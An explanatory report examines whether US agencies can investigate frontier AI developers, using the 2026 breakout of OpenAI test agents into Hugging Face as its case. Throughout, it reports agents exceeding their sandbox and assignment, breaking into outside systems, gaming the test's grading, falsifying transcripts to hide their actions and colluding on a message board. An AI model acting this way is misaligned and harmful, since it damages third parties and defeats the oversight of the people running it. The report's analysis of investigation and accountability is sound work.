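# Whether existing US agencies have the mandate and technical expertise to investigate frontier AI developers' conduct

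## What would an agency need in order to investigate an AI developer?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US agencies have powers that may apply to them. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, and a small center in the Commerce Department tests AI models. None of these bodies exists to investigate why an AI system caused harm, the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes.

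In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own AI agents (programs that use an AI model to plan and act on a computer) had carried it out during an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), published later that month by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to tell anyone.

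Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena wrote in the Guardian on September 8 that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" for an inquiry into how the breach happened technically and how OpenAI conducted itself (quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*).

A mandate is an agency's statutory authority and duty to investigate a defined kind of event or conduct. Expertise means people who can read an AI agent's logs, rerun a model and judge whether a test environment was secure. An agency can have one without the other. A new mandate requires an act of Congress, whereas an agency with enough money can, at least in principle, hire experts. Even so, a White House official conceded in July that hiring for the federal testing team is difficult (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*).

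An agency would also have to investigate both the technical facts and the company's conduct. In their July article, Arnold and Llerena listed the questions that OpenAI's early statements had left open. The technical questions were how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how far the models differed from the ones on public sale. The questions about conduct were how the company detected the breach, how long that took, how fast it warned the victims, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. The last question matters because an OpenAI team had noticed an agent posting on a message board as early as late May, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. An engineer who studied only the model would not find out what the team then did about the posting or whom it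 told.

The claim is about what agencies can do, and a single counterexample would refute it. The two lawyers based it partly on the fact that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. This is limited evidence, because an agency may have a power that it has not used, or has used without announcing it. The lawyers were also arguing for a new federal investigator, and a gap in what existing agencies can do helps their case. The claim therefore needs checking against each agency's statutes and staff.

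### Where the powers come from

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them by statute. The statutes define whom an agency may regulate, what it may demand and what it may do with the answers. A company can challenge in court any demand that exceeds that authority.

A president cannot fill a gap in an agency's legal authority by executive order, which is a written instruction to the executive branch. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, which no statute had authorized. An executive order can set agencies' priorities, have them work together, or direct one of them to use a power it already holds. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of the largest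 models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump has formally established the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Whatever its rank and staff, it too can demand from a developer only what a statute already allows the government to demand. Congress could change that. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

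Compulsory process refers to legal orders that force a person or company to hand over documents or testify. The best known is the subpoena. The FTC can also issue a civil investigative demand, a similar order, before any lawsuit. An agency with this power usually needs no judge's permission to send the order, but it cannot punish a refusal itself and must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the judge considers whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is definite enough, and whether the material is reasonably relevant. A company that defies the resulting court order is in contempt, and the judge can impose fines until it complies.

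The test is generous to agencies. It does mean, though, that the strength of a subpoena depends on the statute behind it.

### Three ways to look at one event

An enforcement investigation examines whether someone broke the law, and it may end in penalties. A safety investigation examines what happened and why, and it ends in findings and recommendations. Pre-release testing examines a model before the public can use it and does not require an incident to have occurred.

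A case from Australia shows how much the choice matters. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on an internal test that asked for figures on Australia's spending on medicines. It broke into a government statistics portal and gained high-level access to write files to the server. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), OpenAI says it discovered the break-in on August 11, 54 days later.

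If the portal had been American, a prosecutor would have asked whether any person intended the intrusion. If nobody did, the criminal case might well end there, with the cause unexplained. A safety investigator would still need to find out how a question about public spending led to a break-in, and why nobody at the company noticed for almost eight weeks. A pre-release tester would give the model hard tasks and watch whether it attacked servers to complete them, but might never learn what happened on June 18.

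People disagree about whether investigations of AI incidents should lead to penalties. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models and wants developers held legally responsible for attacks that their models carry out. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, which reports the subpoena, also quotes the technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck, who says the only workable guardrails are ones with consequences such as prison. Others argue that people who fear a penalty disclose less. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends trying out safe harbors, which would legally protect developers that report early and candidly. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill of November 18, would create a review board with no enforcement power whose findings would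 not assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

Arnold and Llerena's wording does not distinguish between enforcement agencies and safety boards, so an enforcement agency that could establish both the technical facts and the company's conduct would disprove their claim just as a safety board would.

### The six requirements

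An investigation of an AI incident (an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its developer set) requires jurisdiction, notice of the incident, preservation of evidence, the power to compel testimony and documents, expert access and published findings. The two lawyers' articles mention all six, although their one-sentence claim condenses them.

Without jurisdiction the rest is of little use, because a developer can resist any demand that falls outside the agency's statute. Small differences in how a statute defines its terms can determine whether an agency has jurisdiction. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and let the department order a shutdown. The bill counts an incident only if it occurs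 "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses), and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might well not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. That breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

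An agency needs to learn of an incident before it can investigate it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding for themselves at the end of November how, when and what to report after a breakout. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require reports of "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories in those laws apply only after actual harm. The fourth requires, among other things, that the model deceived its developer and that the event demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can know whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, which seems right. These laws also exclude most near misses, the events that could have caused serious harm but did not. GovAI wants developers to report those too, along with incidents during training,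 evaluation and internal use.

To investigate an AI incident, an agency would need the agents' logs, their instructions, the settings of the test environment, and a copy of the exact model version, since a retrained model may not repeat the behavior. A developer can easily lose these records without acting in bad faith, for example by clearing old logs on a routine schedule. Federal law makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, but it may not cover routine deletion by a company that has no reason to expect an inquiry. GovAI therefore recommends that the rules specify in advance which data developers must keep.

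If investigators cannot legally compel testimony or documents, the developer decides where the inquiry stops. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, and OpenAI set their scope. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) collects criticism of these limits. Voluntary reporting also gives companies an incentive to withhold information. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that offer information draw more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

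Documents and testimony may still not be enough. To learn whether an agent would break out again, someone has to run the same model under the same conditions, and a subpoena for documents does not by itself let investigators do this on a developer's machines. When Congress wanted inspectors to enter and examine food plants and workplaces, it granted that power in separate provisions. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, but a promise to private evaluators gives a government agency no right of entry. An agency would need both a legal right to examine the systems and people, whether staff or contractors, who can interpret what they see.

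If an agency keeps its findings secret, other developers can repeat the same mistake and the public cannot tell whether the agency did its job. A full account could expose trade secrets or show attackers an unrepaired weakness, which is a reason to remove passages but a weak reason to publish nothing. An agency that publishes only out of habit can also stop. The Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has stopped publishing its reports. The Associated Press says that members of Congress began asking why in August.

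The table sets out what an agency must have for each requirement to count as met, partly met or not met.

| Requirement | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | A statute covers AI incidents or developers' safety conduct, including internal tests and unreleased models | A statute reaches the developer only if some further fact is present, such as a crime, a deceived customer or a misled investor | No statute reaches the event or the company |
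| Notice of incidents | Developers must report incidents and serious near misses to the agency by a deadline | The duty covers only some incidents, or the reports go to another body | The agency depends on victims, the press or the developer's goodwill |
| Preservation of evidence | Developers must keep specified data as a matter of course, or from the moment of an incident | The duty begins only when an inquiry starts or the company expects one | The agency can only ask |
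| Compulsory process | The agency can compel both documents and testimony, and a court will enforce its demands | It can compel only one of these, or must go through another body | The agency relies on consent |
| Expert access | The agency has a legal right to examine and run the systems, and people able to do so | It has the right without the people, or the people with access only by agreement | It has neither |
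| Published findings | The agency must publish an account of facts and causes | It may publish but need not, or discloses only what a legal case brings out | Law or settled practice keeps the findings secret |

Jurisdiction and compulsory process together correspond to what Arnold and Llerena call the mandate, and expert access corresponds to what they call the expertise. The grades describe what an agency could do if its leaders chose to act, so unused powers count in full. An agency graded "partly met" can still investigate thoroughly in some cases. For example, if its jurisdiction depends on a deceived customer, it can investigate a developer quite thoroughly when there is one, but may have no case when the only victim is a company that never did business with the developer.

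## Who examined the Hugging Face breach, and what were they unable to see?

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of three outside researchers have each published an account. None of them had the power to compel testimony or documents, and OpenAI controlled most of the evidence.

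### From the break-in to the reports

Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, was the first public account. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, including the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was.

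Hugging Face's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which also let them keep the stolen credentials on their own machines. Commercial models would probably also block requests from a government investigator who had no special arrangement with a developer.

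OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes how the company indirectly discovered its own role in the breach. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, where agents had gone on to attack the company's own systems. On July 20, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public the next day. Without the later attack on its own network, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role.

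OpenAI's July 21 announcement left a lot out, and people in the industry asked for more details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among others. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July Hugging Face issued a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research.

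CrowdStrike's job was to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's own network, at Hugging Face and to other companies. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. American courts sometimes treat such work as privileged, so a later investigator might be unable to get CrowdStrike's notes even with a subpoena.

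### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

METR and Redwood Research's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether that could become dangerous. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and spent six days at its offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

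The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The first six closely follow questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

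The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised. A transcript records one agent's run, including the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The board held over 70,000 messages and files from the period under study. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

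The researchers' conclusions depended heavily on what OpenAI gave them. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more, and finally the full message board late on the last day. The first draft of the report said confident conclusions were not possible. On the second visit, the researchers drew messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the researchers had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

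It then invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers first learned on this third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

The report's main finding is that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation communicated through the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release, powered about 95% of the attacking agents, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5%. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway. The researchers searched for agents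 that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

The inquiry also corrected OpenAI's first explanation. In July the company had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored. Many already had the answers but assumed that a grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's version of the test included no such check. The first explanation would suggest guarding the answers more closely, which would have done little to prevent this breach.

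### What the researchers could not see

OpenAI set the period under study, June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the researchers read dates from July 7 or later. Much of what happened fell outside the study period. The table shows who examined each part.

| Question | METR and Redwood | Other published examinations |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did and why, July 7–13 | Yes | OpenAI |
| The extent of the damage at Hugging Face | No | Hugging Face with its forensic specialists; OpenAI with CrowdStrike |
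| Message boards and unauthorized internet access during training, from May | No | OpenAI |
| The takeover of an OpenAI research cluster, July 13–19 | No | OpenAI with CrowdStrike |
| How training produced the behavior | No | OpenAI |
| How OpenAI's staff handled the warnings | No | OpenAI, which was still reviewing this in August |

The last row covers most of what Arnold and Llerena mean by the company's conduct, and OpenAI's own report suggests that an investigator would have many questions about it. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. The next warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the same hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed the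 tests on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The company says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nobody outside the company has published an account of who knew what, or why the information was not passed on.

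The start date also excluded the break-in at the Australian government portal, which OpenAI says it discovered between the researchers' second and third visits. Two weeks before that discovery, the company had said it had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach in its review. The Australian break-in may not contradict that statement.

The researchers also could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked two companies, but it meant that no outsider could rerun the test, for example with different instructions. OpenAI moved copies of the model into restricted storage, so an investigator with a legal right of access could in principle still have it run in a secure setting.

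OpenAI's report says that, in experiments of that general kind, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is one of the report's more reassuring figures, but Wijk and colleagues did not check it. They had not seen the report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

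The logs were incomplete too. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and 13. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. They found it for 93 and identified a likely author for six more. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Part of the gap arose because test machines sometimes reset and wiped an agent's recent history, and because some transcripts break off early. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it handed over were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign to the contrary.

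Falsified entries, a harder problem, appeared in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every falsification the researchers found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out having missed better ones. Investigators of an AI incident may have to assume that the agents have tampered with their own logs.

### The skills the work needed

Reading the model's reasoning was slow and specialized work. The messages and reasoning were full of private shorthand that made little sense out of context, and a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

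This help was unreliable. The analysis contained errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it was often biased toward the agent under review. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. An agency doing this work would need staff who know when to distrust such a tool, and it should probably also use a model from a different developer.

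The researchers also had to work out the order of events, because the transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended but gave no times for individual actions. They estimated those times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When they tested the method against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, though estimates in stretches with few clock readings could be off by hours. Without a reliable order, an investigator cannot tell which agent's discovery set off the attack.

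Other questions required knowledge of how developers test and train models. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. A specialist could have flagged those tasks before the test began. One OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they followed each other's requests so readily. The team could not pursue this because the effects of training were out of scope.

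According to The Decoder's summary, METR says a full investigation would require running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behavior, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for earlier examples. Investigators might also ask for models to be retrained without part of the data, to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. During their six days, METR's own staff had most of the transcripts and some interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

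Cost is another obstacle. The researchers used $400,000 of computing in six days. An agency would need its own budget on that scale, or it would have to accept computing paid for by the developer.

Establishing what the company did takes much more ordinary skills. To find out why staff let the test continue on June 27, investigators would need to read internal messages and question people under oath, which government lawyers do all the time. Existing agencies are best prepared to investigate this part of the story, which no outsider has examined.

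### How independent was the inquiry?

Critics of the inquiry object that OpenAI set the terms. The company chose the dates, agreed on the questions with the researchers, and could remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. It commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the report, so the researchers had to paraphrase the rest.

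The authors themselves supply some of the best evidence for this criticism. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting researchers in again. They say these concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. An agency with subpoena power would not need a developer's invitation to investigate.

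To the inquiry's credit, its own report discloses all of these facts. The first page states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The findings are damaging, and OpenAI twice extended the researchers' access when they said their evidence was too thin, even though the extra data led to more damaging findings. The report calls this an excellent precedent.

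The critics are right about the terms, but their objection applies mostly to what the report leaves out, and there is little reason to doubt its account of what the agents did. The danger is that people will mistake the report for an investigation of OpenAI, though it was never presented as one. On August 31, OpenAI replied to questions from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, partly by pointing to the work of METR and Redwood. In a follow-up letter, Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that the company had still not released the logs he had requested.

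### Other developers, and the call for a federal inquiry

Other developers have this problem too. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). That account came from Anthropic itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks. METR again worked with the companies' consent, and such a broad survey is unlikely to establish the cause of any single incident.

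Also on July 30, a coalition of AI policy, safety and research groups asked the Trump administration in a letter to open an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach. MeriTalk reported that the coalition wanted investigators to determine how the breach occurred, whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent similar incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that published the letter, presents such an inquiry as a basis for further executive action after Trump's June 2 executive order on AI. Public Citizen, another advocacy group, wrote separately to Congress asking it to investigate.

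In their letter to the administration, the signatories also asked for independent auditors to support the federal investigation. MacKenzie repeats this request in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. The government would then supply the authority, and private organizations would supply much of the technical skill. The signatories apparently did not expect federal agencies to manage the technical work with their own staff.

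## Can the FBI and the Justice Department investigate a developer whose model breaks into other systems?

The FBI and the Justice Department, which it is part of, can open a criminal investigation of a developer and force it to hand over evidence. The FBI leads federal investigations of cyberattacks, according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*, and Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Winning a conviction would be much harder than investigating, because federal hacking law punishes people who intend to break in, and so far there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to.

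### The tools of a criminal investigation

The FBI's internal rules let agents open a preliminary investigation when they have information or an allegation that someone may have committed a federal crime. The bureau has laboratories that recover digital evidence and cyber squads in its field offices. It routinely traces stolen credentials from one server to another, as investigators had to do at Hugging Face.

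Prosecutors collect much of their evidence through a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that decides whether to charge someone. They can subpoena documents and sworn testimony in its name without first showing that a crime occurred. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company that objects to a subpoena as irrelevant must show no reasonable possibility that the material would help the inquiry. A company has no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so it must produce even records that incriminate it. Its employees have that right when they testify, but prosecutors can obtain an order that compels them to answer and bars the use of their answers against them.

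A search warrant requires more, because a judge must find probable cause, which means a fair probability that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. Agents can then arrive without warning and copy the company's files themselves.

### What the hacking statute requires

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014), it protects government computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet. The table lists the offenses closest to an AI agent's break-in.

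| Offense | What must happen | Required mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Someone enters a computer without authorization, or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information | Intentional access |
| Computer fraud, (a)(4) | Unauthorized access furthers a fraud and yields something of value | Knowing access and intent to defraud |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Someone sends a program or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
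| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Unauthorized access damages a computer | Intentional access, reckless damage |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Unauthorized access causes damage and financial loss | Intentional access only |

The first offense fits the Hugging Face breach best. The agents entered Hugging Face's internet-connected servers without permission and took credentials and internal data. If an OpenAI employee had done this by hand, prosecutors would have had a simple case.

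The difficulty is proving that the access was "intentional". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Justice Department's manual, which says prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Hugging Face locked out the last agents on July 13, and OpenAI says it found the stolen credentials on July 20. If that account is true, nobody at OpenAI knew of the break-in while it was happening. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute.

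Michael Zweiback, a former prosecutor who led the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, believes the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* But the CFAA's "reckless damage" offense requires intentional access and applies recklessness only to the damage, so a company that carelessly let an agent out has not committed it.

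In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorized access but did not have to prove that he intended the harm. Morris had designed his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was running its agents in an environment that was supposed to contain them.

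OpenAI could not easily rely on the exemption for security researchers. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith research, meaning access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The fuller definition in Legal News also requires the researcher to work in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI's test was research, but its agents entered Hugging Face to look for clues about how the test was scored rather than to fix a flaw.

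### Would knowledge of earlier breakouts change the result?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance. He told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth incident, a developer knows what its models can do. The argument has become stronger since July. The Los Angeles Times reports that by late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had hacked outside organizations.

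Knowing that a model might break out is different from intending it to. In criminal law, someone who is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway is reckless, and earlier incidents are good evidence of recklessness. They become evidence of intent only when the outcome is close to certain. If a model escaped on nearly every run and its developer kept running it with the same weak barriers, a jury might infer that the developer meant it to escape. The inference would be easier if staff watched a break-in happen and let it continue. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, a company also counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

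On the public record, the Hugging Face breach falls well short of this. Staff had found agents in control of an internal system on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later, but that system belonged to OpenAI. The company says it did not discover the June break-in at the Australian government portal until August. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. His complaint alleges that the company admitted to losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but made only 27 public, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If the allegation is correct, a prosecutor would want to know how many of the incidents came before July 11 and who had heard about them.

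The knowledge may also have been spread across the company. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident, for example, may not have known about the agents' message board. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's knowledge. Other courts have been wary of this approach, particularly for offenses that require intent. Even the company's combined knowledge might amount only to awareness of a risk.

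### Can a model be a company's agent in law?

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested a different route at a Senate hearing around the end of September. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached (Johnson quotes the remark in full).

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), courts have held corporations criminally liable for what their agents do within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, even when the agents disobeyed instructions. If an AI model counted as such an agent, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it had told the model to stay inside the test. The transcripts in which AI agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment would become evidence of intent.

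Existing law weighs against attributing an AI model's intent to its developer. In law, an agent is a person or an organization, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An instrument has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner. Prosecutors could reply that the CFAA defines a "person" to include any "legal or other entity", but reading those words to cover software would be a bold step. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that it would be hard to attribute an AI agent's intentions to the company. A court could decide otherwise, since the Restatement was written about much simpler programs, but the defendant would have a serious objection that it had no fair warning of such a rule.

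### What the administration has said it will pursue

Section 4 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June 2 executive order, directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It names the CFAA and the statutes on identity fraud and wire fraud. It also covers people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully when someone later uses that data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers who analyzed the order for their clients, describe this as a direction to enforce existing statutes. The order creates no new crime and does not change the mental state each offense requires, so it covers a developer whose test went wrong only if the developer broke one of the listed laws. Victims cannot sue to make the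 department act on the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

FBI Director Kash Patel described narrower priorities for the bureau before the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 15. Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened his own inquiry into the breach, asked him about the incidents. Patel answered that the FBI should use its resources to go after people who create such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", the Los Angeles Times reports. He added that the government should not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered and spread. The July breach fits neither description, because a lawful company's own model broke into another firm without a criminal taking it over. A later director could change these priorities without new legislation.

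The same day, Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law, but that its role was not to regulate AI (Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026)). Infobae's *Todd Blanche advierte que el Departamento de Justicia investigará cualquier delito* (2026) lists AI-related cases that all involve accusations of familiar crimes: executives of an AI company allegedly inflated its revenue, three people allegedly diverted AI servers to China, and a group allegedly used ChatGPT to forge medical records.

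Blanche also told Bloomberg that he would not investigate or prosecute AI companies "when there's not a statute that they're violating", according to Townhall's *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (2026). This is the right rule for bringing charges, but it is circular as a rule for opening investigations, because the department often cannot tell whether a company broke a statute until it has investigated what the company's staff knew. After reports that OpenAI's agents had probed federal websites, including a failed attempt to hack the Education Department's, Blanche repeated that no new laws were needed. OpenAI said none of these incidents was a breach.

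By early December, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had announced a criminal investigation of a developer over these incidents, and no federal charges had become public. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no investigation exists, because the department does not usually confirm its investigations. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* reports that in July the FBI declined even to say whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the breach. The only announced criminal investigation is in Arizona, where Attorney General Kris Mayes said on November 18 that her office was investigating OpenAI and other companies over the apparent infiltration of banks by AI agents (Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026)).

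### What a criminal inquiry would leave out

The public might learn very little from even a vigorous federal investigation. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure forbids prosecutors and grand jurors from disclosing what happens before a grand jury, with limited exceptions. Witnesses may describe their own testimony, but the government cannot simply publish a report when it decides not to charge. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that even the Justice Department's civil lawyers need a court order to see grand jury material for use in a civil case. A regulator would have to collect the evidence again with its own powers. If prosecutors bring charges, some facts come out in the indictment, at trial or in a settlement.

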